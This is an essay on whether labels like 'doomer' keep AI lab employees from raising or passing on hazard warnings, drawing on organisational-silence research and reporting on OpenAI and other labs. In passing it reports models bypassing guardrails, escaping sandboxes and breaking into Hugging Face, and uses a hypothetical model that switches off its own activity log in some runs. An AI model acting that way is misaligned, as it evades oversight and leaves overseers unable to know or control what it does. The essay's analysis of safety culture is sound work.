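# Pejorative labels for safety-worried staff and whether their warnings are escalated inside AI labs

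## What would it mean for a label to stop a warning inside an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their employees think the technology could do severe harm, up to and including human extinction, and critics of that view mock them with words such as "doomer". Whether such labels do practical damage is a narrower question than whether they are unfair. A label would do such damage if, for example, an engineer found something dangerous in a model but kept it to herself, or reported a milder version, because she didn't want colleagues to think she was a doomer. The people who could have dealt with the danger would then not learn about it, or not learn how serious it was.

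### What lab staff see first

Employees of a frontier lab are often the first to learn of a hazard, and for a while they may be the only ones.

Much of what staff see comes from testing. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Many of the cases were not yet public. The figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of which deliberately provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Someone at the lab still has to decide which results are warnings and which are noise.

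People inside a lab are also the first to see security gaps. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI staff noticed early signs of trouble weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

Warnings can also concern what to release and when. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if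 that hurt the company. Outsiders can't settle who is right because they can't use the models in dispute.

Staff may also be the first to see misuse. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police what it had seen. Eight months later, according to the authorities, the user killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

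Outsiders still rely heavily on staff to learn what happens inside a lab, because outside testers see little of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while many of the risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally. No outside evaluator had worked inside a lab's own systems until March 2026, when a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The chief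 executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments, which would make outsiders less dependent on staff.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names trade secrecy and copyright among the legal obstacles to disclosure and treats whistleblowing as one possible way around them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a role for whistleblowers in exposing misconduct and systemic risks, and cites a 2024 open letter in which current and former lab employees asked for "A Right to Warn". Both works are about disclosure to the outside world, but most warnings, if they are passed on at all, start with one employee telling another.

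### Voice, silence and psychological safety

Researchers who study organisations use "voice" to mean an employee speaking up about problems at work, usually to someone more senior. They use "silence" to mean knowingly withholding a concern, so an engineer who has noticed nothing is not silent in this sense. *Enigma of Silence in Organizations* (Yıldız, 2013) quotes a definition by Pinder and Harlos that concerns withholding from people who seem able to change things. Under that definition, at least, an engineer who complains to a friend over lunch but never tells anyone with authority is still silent.

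Yıldız sets out a standard classification of silence by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, defensive silence from self-protection, and prosocial silence from a wish to protect other people or the organisation, as when an employee guards confidential information. A lab will have plenty of prosocial silence for good reasons, since careless talk about a security hole can help an attacker. If a label silences anyone, their silence would probably be mostly defensive.

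Psychological safety makes defensive silence less likely. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined it as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", meaning that members trust the team not to embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. She distinguished it from group cohesiveness, because close-knit groups can be less willing to disagree. In 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, she found that psychological safety was associated with what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and talking about errors. The study covered only one firm, and the association does not by itself show which caused which.

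Her earlier work in hospitals shows that the belief can differ between teams in the same hospital. A nurse in one team told her that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a drug error, while a nurse in another said, "You get put on trial!" A lab with thousands of employees could have both kinds of team, so the answer to a question like "is it safe to speak up at OpenAI?" may depend on the team.

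Edmondson proposed that before people reveal an error, they also need to believe that the team can do something useful with the information. In her data, confidence in the team's abilities had no separate link with learning behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety. The idea is still worth keeping, because an employee who expects no result from speaking up, an expectation called futility, has little reason to do it, however kind her colleagues are.

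Silence can also spread beyond individuals. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for the "widespread withholding of information about potential problems or issues by employees", and treated it as a property of the whole organisation. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, explains how it can arise from thin evidence. Someone dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, perhaps wrongly, and the story spreads until many people believe that dissent hurts their chances of promotion. Morrison and Milliken warn that managers may then take the silence for agreement. By the same logic, a mocking word aimed at one person could affect everyone, and a single joke in a large meeting might be enough.

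### Raise, relay, act

A hazard report is a specific statement to someone in the organisation that a system, decision or practice may cause harm. For example, "Our monitor missed 11 attacks out of 200" is a hazard report, while "I think superhuman AI will end badly" is a general view about AI risk. Escalation means passing a hazard report upward until it reaches someone with the power to act on it. It has three steps: an employee raises the report by telling someone, each intermediary relays it, and a decision-maker acts, which here means responding to it in some way.

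Suppose a researcher is testing a model nine days before its release. It behaves well in the standard tests, but when she rewrites the tasks to look like ordinary office work, the model switches off its own activity log in 11 of 200 runs. A flaw in her rewritten tasks may be the cause, and she would need two weeks to find out.

She could keep it to herself without anyone knowing, but she raises the report by telling her team lead. The lead believes her, but has already asked for one delay this year, and passes the news to the executive in charge of the release as a line in a weekly update, "some odd logging behaviour, looking into it". The lead has relayed the report but left out the number and the request for time. The executive sees nothing in that line for the board's safety committee, and the board approves the release on schedule, though nobody in the chain lied or ordered anyone to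 be quiet.

If the whole finding had reached the board, the directors might have delayed the launch, asked for more tests, or judged the risk acceptable and gone ahead. Under the scheme, each of these counts as acting, because the criterion is whether someone with power considered the report, not whether they decided well.

Researchers have long studied the kind of softening that happens in the middle of the story. Psychologists call the general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to their superiors. They add that hierarchy appears to strengthen this reluctance, though the evidence on who filters information most is inconsistent.

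Real labs have versions of this ladder. Charnock and colleagues would have embedded evaluators report serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government body if those fail. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Raising Concerns Policy" for employees. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the policy guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

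When a warning must pass through several people, a little more reluctance at each step can substantially reduce its chance of reaching the top. Suppose a report must go from researcher to lead, from lead to executive and from executive to board, and each hand-off has a 90% chance of success. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If reluctance lowers the chance of each hand-off to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 51%. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes a single route and independent hand-offs. The odds would be considerably better if the researcher could write directly to the chief executive, or if five colleagues spotted the same fault.

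### The hypothesis

The claim to test is this: *a stigmatising word for people who worry about severe AI risk raises the social cost that employees expect from reporting a hazard, and as a result they raise fewer hazard reports, intermediaries relay fewer, or the reports arrive softened.*

The claim rests on a simple picture of how people decide to speak. Yıldız summarises research in which employees voice a concern only if they believe that doing so will be effective and will not cost them too much personally. In shorthand, an employee speaks when

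p × b > c

where p is the chance that the report changes anything, b is how much she values that change, and c is the personal cost she expects. Part of c is material, such as a lost job or bonus. Another part is social, such as lost respect or a reputation for hysteria. The hypothesis says that a label adds to the social part, and that for some employees the addition is enough to tip the balance. The word need not be aimed at them. They only need to expect it.

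If p is close to zero, the employee stays quiet with or without the label. If b is enormous because she thinks lives are at stake tomorrow, the label should hardly matter. It should have the most effect on doubtful findings of moderate severity, like the 11 runs in 200, where a reasonable person could decide either to report or to stay quiet. These may also be the findings a lab most needs to hear about early.

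### What the hypothesis does not claim

A label stopping a warning is different from a lab hearing a warning and overruling it, though people often confuse the two. The Tumbler Ridge case shows the difference. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, in The Decoder, reports that about a dozen employees discussed going to the police and management decided against it. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that a group of staff debated the matter and decided not to go to the police because the account did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. The lawsuits that Bond covered allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode a recommendation from the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claims about internal decision-making false. These versions conflict over who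 decided and why, but in all of them employees raised the concern. If something went wrong, it was in the final decision, and none of the versions involves a label.

In a harder case, an executive receives a full report and dismisses it because its author is a known "doomer". The label influences the executive but does not silence the employee, so this case needs separate evidence about how people receive warnings.

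Whether labels sway public debate is a separate question. The word "doomer" might lose a bill votes in Congress without discouraging any lab engineer from reporting concerns, or it might keep a junior researcher quiet in a meeting even if it has no effect on the public.

A warning that someone withholds for fear of mockery counts as stopped, whether or not it is correct. A lab that investigated every hunch would get nothing else done, which is an argument for a little mockery, but mockery penalizes people however good their evidence is. It deters those who care about their standing, and there is no obvious reason why they would be wrong more often than others.

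### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a documented case in which an employee knew of a specific hazard, withheld or toned down a warning about it, and said at the time that a label was the reason. The decision-maker would also confirm that the report never came. Successive drafts of a memo could show the softening directly. The hypothesis would also gain support if a team where people say "doomer" filed fewer reports than a similar team in the same lab facing similar hazards. An experiment could go further by randomly exposing some participants to the label and counting how many in each group report a problem.

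A survey in which employees say they fear the label shows that they expect bad consequences for speaking up. It doesn't show that the label stops warnings, because many people expect such consequences and speak up anyway.

It would count against the hypothesis if reports were as frequent where the label is common as where it is rare, or if silent employees gave other reasons and would have kept quiet without the label. So would records showing that reports still reach the lab's leaders when they come from people whose colleagues openly mock them.

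All of this is hard to collect because warnings that nobody raises leave no record. A low number of hazard reports could mean that a lab is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. The label may also be a result of reporting, since the people who raise the most concerns are the most likely to be called doomers. In that case, the people called doomers would report the most even if the label had silenced everyone around them.

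## Which labels are used, and are they used inside the labs?

An engineer at a frontier lab is unlikely to soften a report because of a label unless she expects to hear it from people whose opinion matters to her, such as her manager or teammates. There is plenty of evidence that outsiders mock people who worry about AI, but much less that lab staff mock their colleagues for it.

### The words and what they imply

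"Doomer" was internet slang for someone resigned to catastrophe before it was applied to AI. It is unclear who first used it this way, but the business press was doing so by November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), an article in The Economist, divided the technology industry into "doomers", who thought unchecked AI threatened humanity's existence and so wanted stricter rules, and "boomers", who played down that danger and stressed the benefits.

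That definition combines a belief with a policy, and many people hold the belief without wanting much of the policy. In May 2023, according to the same article, some 350 scientists and executives, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned in a statement of a "risk of extinction" from AI. None of the companies that backed the statement paused its own work. If the belief alone made someone a doomer, the word would apply to much of the labs' leadership.

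In *are you high-agency or an NPC?* (2025), Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who covers AI industry culture, credits "decel" to the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. She notes that it echoes "incel", a despised online subculture of men who cannot find sexual partners, and lists "low-T", for low testosterone, as a related term. The word insults someone's manliness as much as their opinions. Some e/accs have also called people worried about AI safety "basically terrorists" on social media.

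The e/acc movement has wealthy backers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!" on the weekend of Altman's firing. Fortune (2023) interpreted the post as a sign that he saw the dispute as one between accelerationists and doomers.

"Alarmist" is an ordinary English word. It accuses a person of exaggerating danger, whatever they believe about the future, so it may fit a hazard report better than the newer insults do. A manager who thinks 11 bad runs out of 200 don't matter can call the engineer who reports them an alarmist, even if she has never thought about human extinction.

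Critics also use the vocabulary of religion. Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, writes of "cultlike fervor" among effective altruists in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and count rogue AI among the gravest problems. Belonging to it became embarrassing after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor and was later convicted of fraud. According to Hao, many people in the tech industry quickly cut ties with the movement, but its social networks, values and jargon survived.

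That episode suggests that tech workers drop a label once it starts to hurt them. They seem to have dropped only the name, though, and concern about AI continued. An engineer could likewise avoid sounding like a doomer and still report what she found.

### People who call themselves doomers

Some people apply these labels to themselves. In the Democracy Now! interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao spoke of people who "self-identify as doomers" and of a researcher who "identified as a boomer". The safety community's jargon had already made such language familiar. Hao's book describes how terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, spread from online forums into the wider industry. Among colleagues who casually share these estimates, calling someone a doomer may mean little more than that their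 estimate is high.

Some people call themselves doomers, which makes the word hard to interpret as evidence. "Ask the doomers" in a chat message could express contempt or affection, or it could just be the quickest way to refer to the safety team. People who cheerfully use the word for themselves probably don't fear it, though a colleague who has kept her worries private might.

### The case for the word, and the words for the other side

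People who use "doomer" as a criticism argue that technology is the main reason people are richer, healthier and freer than their ancestors. They conclude that delaying AI would delay cures and prosperity, a nearly certain loss, while the catastrophe is speculative. On this reasoning, wanting to slow AI down is a serious mistake, and a blunt label for it is fair. Sun, who doesn't share the contempt, paraphrases their view as a belief that doomers would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and would still be peasants on farms.

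They also say that the predictions have failed. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Hao, who is not an accelerationist, also finds the doomers' case weak. She told Democracy Now! that when she asked people in both camps, they could not explain how AI would lead to utopia or ruin. She also said that the doomers' expectation rests on an assumption that human intelligence is entirely computational.

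Some critics also suspect self-interest. The Economist article observed that the worriers tended to work for early leaders in the AI race, which kept their models proprietary and might gain from strict rules, while the boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. Either side could be self-interested, but this observation about companies is little evidence of why a particular engineer is worried.

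The argument about delay is serious, but it is an objection to a policy. An executive who thinks the fear of extinction is nonsense still needs to know that a monitor missed 11 attacks out of 200. People also use "doomer" too broadly. According to Sun, lobbyists for the chip maker Nvidia dismissed supporters of export controls on chips as peddling "doomer science fiction", but people can support export controls without expecting an apocalypse.

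People worried about AI safety also have insults for their opponents, and "reckless" is probably the most serious. Hao writes that Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, played up the contrast between the two companies, portraying itself as principled and cautious and OpenAI as toying recklessly with humanity's future. "Accelerationist" is a weaker insult because so many of the people it targets chose the name, and Sun jokes that AI safety people wish they had a slur half as sticky as "doomer". She uses "vice signalling" for start-ups that advertise their irresponsibility, such as Mechanize, which promises to replace all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything".

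People could also stay silent to avoid these labels. In a team that prides itself on caution, a researcher who thinks a safety test is worthless might not say so for fear of looking reckless, and the lab would go on relying on a bad test.

### Sun on "doomer" as a low-status label

In her 2025 essay, a half-joking glossary of Silicon Valley slang, Sun calls being a decel or a doomer "the lowest-status thing a person can be". Zershaaneh Qureshi asked her about the claim in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Sun said she had mostly meant start-ups and venture capital, and that it was "less true at the AI labs", where plenty of people are doomers themselves. Qureshi's written summary of the episode leaves out that qualification and calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label.

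In long off-the-record conversations, Sun also asked researchers at frontier labs for their broad views on AI, including what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost none had any advice to offer. She doesn't report asking what they call each other, so her view of the label does not necessarily come from these conversations. She does say it is not uncommon for researchers there to put the chance of AI killing everybody at something like 10%. That makes the label look less dangerous inside the labs, because a belief is harder to stigmatise when many colleagues share it.

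Qureshi then asked how the low status of safety concerns affects the labs, and Sun answered mainly about recruitment. She said that talent is scarce and that the culture influences whether young people work on safety or on capabilities, which means making models more powerful. If caution looks uncool, she argued, some impressionable people will never enter the field. She added that the insult has been extremely effective in Washington, where Andreessen, Sacks and others have tied AI safety to "woke" regulation in the minds of the American right.

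Sun was more optimistic about technical safety research. It has funding and a professional community, and most people who build capabilities want their models to be aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. Badly aligned models are also hard to sell. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, have made the subject more prestigious by warning about the dangers. A safety researcher might get "made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen", but would keep the respect of technical colleagues. Sun worried more about journalists, academics and policy researchers, who have less funding and whose peers may mock them for taking extreme risks seriously.

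Sun did not say whether the label stops hazard reports, but her point about recruitment suggests another reason warnings might not reach executives. If mockery keeps cautious people from applying, a lab will have fewer employees who look for hazards or recognise them. Executives would then know as little about hazards as if employees were keeping silent.

Sun also described an opposing incentive. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, and many of the best ones care about safety, so an executive who doesn't care has a reason to pretend otherwise. Open contempt for doomers could hurt hiring at such a company.

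### Boomers and doomers at OpenAI

Hao's book looks like the best place to find lab employees using these labels. According to The Nation (2025), she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and drew on company memos and Slack messages.

*Gods and Demons* says that two movements, the AI safety community and the e/accs, "became colloquially known as the Doomers and Boomers", but doesn't say who called them that. It then applies the words to OpenAI. Some people, it reports, saw the company as a battleground where Boomers were pulling a nonprofit rooted in Doomer thinking towards making money. Doomers came to feel that Altman was turning work they had begun as safety research against their values. Here "Doomer" is the narrator's capitalised shorthand for a faction, and "Safety clan" is used in much the same way. The passage quotes no message or meeting in which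 one employee calls another a doomer.

The Economist used the boomer/doomer pair a year and a half before Hao's book came out, so she didn't invent it, but she seems to have used it with her sources. In a podcast interview, *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao*, she recalled asking boomers whether Altman was a boomer and doomers whether he was a doomer, and both groups said yes. Her point was that Altman told different people different things, but the story also suggests that her sources understood the categories and were willing to answer in those terms.

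Most likely, Hao used the words to group people, and some of those people would have accepted their labels. That establishes that there were factions at OpenAI, and perhaps a shared vocabulary for them, but not that anyone there used "doomer" to put a colleague down.

Sorting staff into two camps can also make an office look more neatly divided than it was. In *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, Tom Johnson, a technical writer, treats the two camps as Hao's framing of the company's conflicts. He admires the reporting but finds her picture of the ideological struggle somewhat one-sided, because he suspects she doesn't take the prospect of human-level AI seriously.

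### Direct evidence, lab by lab

Nearly all the other known evidence also comes from OpenAI. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which drew on private memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who led safety work there before he co-founded Anthropic (Semafor, 2026). The reporters interviewed more than a hundred people, and some who sided with Altman portrayed Sutskever and Amodei as hysterical "doomers" who believed that their software would come alive and kill them.

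This is the closest thing to a recorded use of "doomer" against people who had raised concerns inside a lab. However, the interviewees included investors, friends and competitors as well as staff, and the article doesn't say which of them talked this way. They were also speaking after both men had left OpenAI, and the article doesn't show that a colleague called Sutskever a doomer while he was still there. One former employee did recall that by 2023 Sutskever "was getting super safety-pilled", which could be mockery or ordinary San Francisco slang.

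The same investigation includes a clearer case of a label being used to explain a warning. OpenAI's board said it had fired Altman because he was not consistently candid. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who was advising Altman, has insisted that the firing was a coup by rogue "effective altruists", and Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, told Microsoft's chief executive that it might be down to "effective-altruism craziness". Both explanations replaced a complaint about honesty with a label for the people who made it. But neither man was responding to a subordinate, and the directors had already fired Altman.

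An unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees who signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset". If so, anyone at OpenAI who worried about catastrophe would have been badly outnumbered. But one source is unlikely to have known the views of 770 people, and there were other reasons to sign. Employees stood to lose a lucrative share sale if Altman stayed out, and even Mira Murati, an executive who had supplied material for the case against him, signed the letter.

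Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial in 2026. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that private journals, texts and emails exposed factions among OpenAI's staff. Such records might have shown whether staff used the word "doomer", but the judge had barred any discussion of existential threats from AI, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported, so the lawyers had little reason to show the jury a message about doomers. The word's absence from the testimony would therefore not show that staff didn't use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he received insults over a security memo, but those were of a different kind.

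There appears to be no public first-hand evidence of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI using "doomer", "decel" or "cult" against a colleague. How staff there would react to these labels can only be guessed from each company's reputation. "Doomer" may cause little offence at Anthropic, which was founded partly out of concern about catastrophe. It might offend more at Meta, whose best-known AI scientist in 2023, Yann LeCun, appeared to The Economist to sympathise with the accelerationists. Reactions may also vary between teams within a lab, as psychological safety does.

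## How could fear of a label keep a warning from being raised or passed on?

Some lab staff may fear being called doomers, whether or not their colleagues use the word. Some office workers described a fear of being labeled in interviews from 2003, before frontier labs existed.

### Forty interviews about keeping quiet

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. The employees had volunteered from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They worked in consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. The researchers asked them whether they felt comfortable raising problems with people above them, whether they had ever felt unable to, and what they thought would have happened if they had spoken up. The researchers then listed every reason for silence in the transcripts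 and recorded which employees had mentioned each one.

Of the 40 people in the sample, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise something they considered important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. This is mildly encouraging for hazard reports, because raising a finding about one model is more like discussing a task than complaining about company strategy. Still, 35% of the sample had kept quiet about faulty processes, poor organisational performance or ideas for improvement. A man at a not-for-profit said that when there were "holes in the research process", staff generally didn't tell the project directors.

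Most people gave more than one reason for keeping quiet, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason for silence | Share | People out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| *Fears and beliefs* | | |
| Being labelled or viewed negatively | 30% | 12 |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Futility | 25% | 10 |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% | 8 |
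| *The person or the organisation* | | |
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% | 12 |
| Unsupportive or distant supervisor | 20% | 8 |

Milliken and colleagues describe fear of a negative label as the most frequently mentioned reason for staying silent. It was the most common fear, but slightly more people mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, and only three more people mentioned fear of a label than fear of retaliation. The category is also broad, since it includes people who worried that others would think less of them, whether or not they had a particular word in mind.

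The words that did come up were "troublemaker", "tattletale" and "complainer". An employee can avoid all three by saying nothing, because they describe what a person does. "Doomer" refers to beliefs, so an engineer might get the name for her opinions, or for joining the safety team, without ever reporting a fault.

One interviewee who worked in sales and trading said that she and other women there did not complain about sexual harassment because "you can get labels very quickly". Her account comes close to showing that fear of a label can keep someone from reporting a specific problem she knows about. But she also said that management did not want to get involved, so she may have expected a complaint to achieve nothing.

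### How expected costs lead to silence

Milliken and colleagues used these answers to build a model of how employees decide to stay silent. The model starts with how junior an employee is, how hierarchical her organisation is, and how well she gets on with her boss. These factors affect how likely she thinks speaking up is to earn her a label, damage a relationship, lead to punishment or hurt someone else, and whether she expects it to change anything. The more likely the bad outcomes seem to her, and the less she expects speaking up to achieve, the more likely she is to keep quiet.

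On this account, the 13 people who mentioned inexperience or low rank may also have feared a label. A new employee has little reputation to fall back on, so she may see a label as more likely and more damaging than a colleague who has been there ten years would.

The researchers compare the reasoning to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her report will lead to a fix, and the fix is worth 10 to her on some private scale. Speaking up is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. A label would cost her 8 on the same scale. If she puts the chance of getting the label at 0.1, the expected cost is 0.8, and she speaks. If she puts it at 0.3, the expected cost is 2.4, and she stays quiet. In symbols, the personal cost c in the earlier inequality has become a probability times a loss, and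 she speaks when

p × b > q × L

where q is the chance of the label and L is the damage it would do. With these made-up numbers she changes her mind at q = 0.25. The hazard is exactly the same on either side of that line.

Her decision to report depends on how likely she thinks a label is, and grapevine stories like the one about the missed promotion can inflate that estimate. Milliken and colleagues add that fear itself distorts the estimate, citing research in which frightened people more easily recalled information that matched their fear and so overestimated the danger. If the real chance of a label is 0.1 but staff believe it is 0.3, the lab loses the report because they misjudged its culture.

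It can also be hard to say whether the label or futility silenced her. If she thought the chance of a fix was only 0.05, speaking up would have an expected benefit of 0.5, and the label's small expected harm of 0.8 would be enough to keep her quiet. Removing either the label or the futility could have been enough to make her speak, which is a problem for any survey that asks people to name their reasons one by one.

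An engineer whom everyone already calls a doomer has less to lose from one more report, so her L is smaller. Fear of the label should therefore most deter people who don't yet have it, especially those whose colleagues regard them as level-headed.

An employee deciding whether to raise or pass on a warning would bear the label alone, but a repair that spares the company a disaster matters to her decision only as far as she cares about the company or the people at risk.

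Few people make calculations like these before a meeting, and Milliken and colleagues concede that an expected-utility account leaves out emotion. A single bad experience can make someone cautious for years, without any weighing of probabilities. One man told the researchers that when he offered new ideas at a meeting, senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy and later sent him unkind emails. He had been cautious about speaking ever since.

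### Why a label might cost so much

Milliken and colleagues use their second model, which they call "speculative theory building", to try to explain why people fear labels. It describes what employees think will happen to someone who is labelled negatively. The researchers did not follow any labelled people to see whether it did happen.

Milliken and colleagues take the underlying theory from a 1995 chapter by Blake Ashforth and Ronald Humphrey, two scholars of organisations. Labelling someone puts her in a category that comes with a ready-made set of traits. Troublemakers, for instance, are supposedly untrustworthy and always stirring things up. As the label spreads, people who have never worked with her tend to assume it is accurate and interpret her actions in light of it. In Milliken and colleagues' example, Joe the troublemaker asks a question at a meeting, and his colleagues assume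 he wants to cause trouble when he only wants something clarified. They begin to treat him differently, which can produce the behaviour they expected.

Ashforth and Humphrey (1997), in *The Ubiquity and Potency of Labeling in Organizations*, argue that people use labels to reduce confusing information about others to something short and usable. In the process, they say, the labelled person loses her individuality, and colleagues come to treat an arbitrary word as a fact. They also argue that a label takes hold when people compare their own impressions of someone with those of credible peers and people in power. That would make a manager's mockery more damaging than a venture capitalist's. Their argument is theoretical, however, and was not about AI companies.

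In the second model, the label first causes the employee to lose trust and credibility. Colleagues become more distant and may leave her out of important discussions. She then finds it harder to get their cooperation, which hurts her work and her chances of promotion. Her poorer work damages her credibility further, and the cycle repeats. A woman in financial services told the interviewers that once people call you a troublemaker, "it's very, very difficult to get any work done", and that many people with such labels leave.

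Milliken and colleagues explain the fear in terms of social capital, the trust and goodwill a person can draw on through her relationships. An engineer at a lab needs a lot of it because she depends on other people for computing time, access to models and honest reviews of her results. If colleagues stop inviting her to planning meetings, she will also hear about fewer hazards.

By this logic, someone could stay quiet about a hazard because she cares about safety. If she expects to need her credibility for a serious warning next year, she may decide not to risk it by reporting 11 runs out of 200 that looked odd. That decision would be reasonable if the runs turned out to be harmless, but bad if they were the first sign of the serious problem.

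The cycle depends on colleagues thinking less of people who are given the label. It might never start in a team where half the members cheerfully call themselves doomers.

### Why an intermediary might not pass a report on

The interviews covered people's own concerns, but an intermediary faces much the same choice. A team lead who forwards an alarming finding is partly vouching for it, and if it turns out to be a false alarm, the executive may remember who sent it. The lead may also have less invested in the finding than the researcher who made it.

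Older studies that Milliken and colleagues cite suggest that subordinates filter bad news most when they hope for promotion and when they don't trust their boss, though the evidence is mixed. Many team leads hope for promotion. First-level supervisors are usually the first to hear a hazard report. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers that Morrison and Milliken mention, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

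In the earlier example of a three-step chain, about 73% of reports arrived when each person passed them on with probability 0.9. If that probability falls to 0.7, only about 34% arrive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is less than half as many, even though each person could still honestly say that they pass on most reports.

If five employees reported the same fault through five separate chains of this kind, the chance that at least one report arrived would be about 88%. But chains inside one company are rarely separate. If all five ended with the same executive assistant, who decided once whether the matter was worth the executive's time and had a 70% chance of saying yes, the chance could not exceed 70%. Fear of a label could also affect all five chains at once, because everyone in them shares the same culture.

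### Softer wording

People who fear a label can still report a hazard, but in words too mild to earn them the label. The team lead who wrote "some odd logging behaviour, looking into it" did this. Softening a report is attractive because the writer can feel that she has done her duty, and she can point to the report if anyone asks later.

A study of airline pilots found that mild wording was common when the listener had a higher rank. For the NASA report *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer gave 157 American airline pilots eight written scenarios in which the other pilot makes a mistake, and asked what they would say. Captains correcting a first officer mostly used commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers correcting a captain mostly used hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which refers to a storm on the radar. They were more direct when the risk was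 high, but hints were still their most common choice. Fischer didn't ask whether the first officers feared a label, and their lower rank alone may explain the hints.

Hints do not always fail. In a follow-up, 63 pilots rated how effective different ways of correcting an error would be. They rated hints highly and commands consistently lower, and they preferred messages that included a reason. These were opinions about written examples, and a tired captain in a storm might miss a hint that looks clear on paper. Still, the result suggests that a warning can be polite as long as it keeps the facts, as in "This may be nothing, but the model switched off its log in 11 of 200 runs."

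Someone who hears a hint in person can also ask the speaker what it means, but when a weekly update reaches a board, the person who could explain it may be three levels below the board.

Climate science offers a closer parallel, because sceptics of global warming have for decades accused climate scientists of "alarmism", a label also used in AI. In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that the scientists had, if anything, understated the changes. In 2001, for example, the UN's climate panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and suggest that fear of being called alarmist may be one cause.

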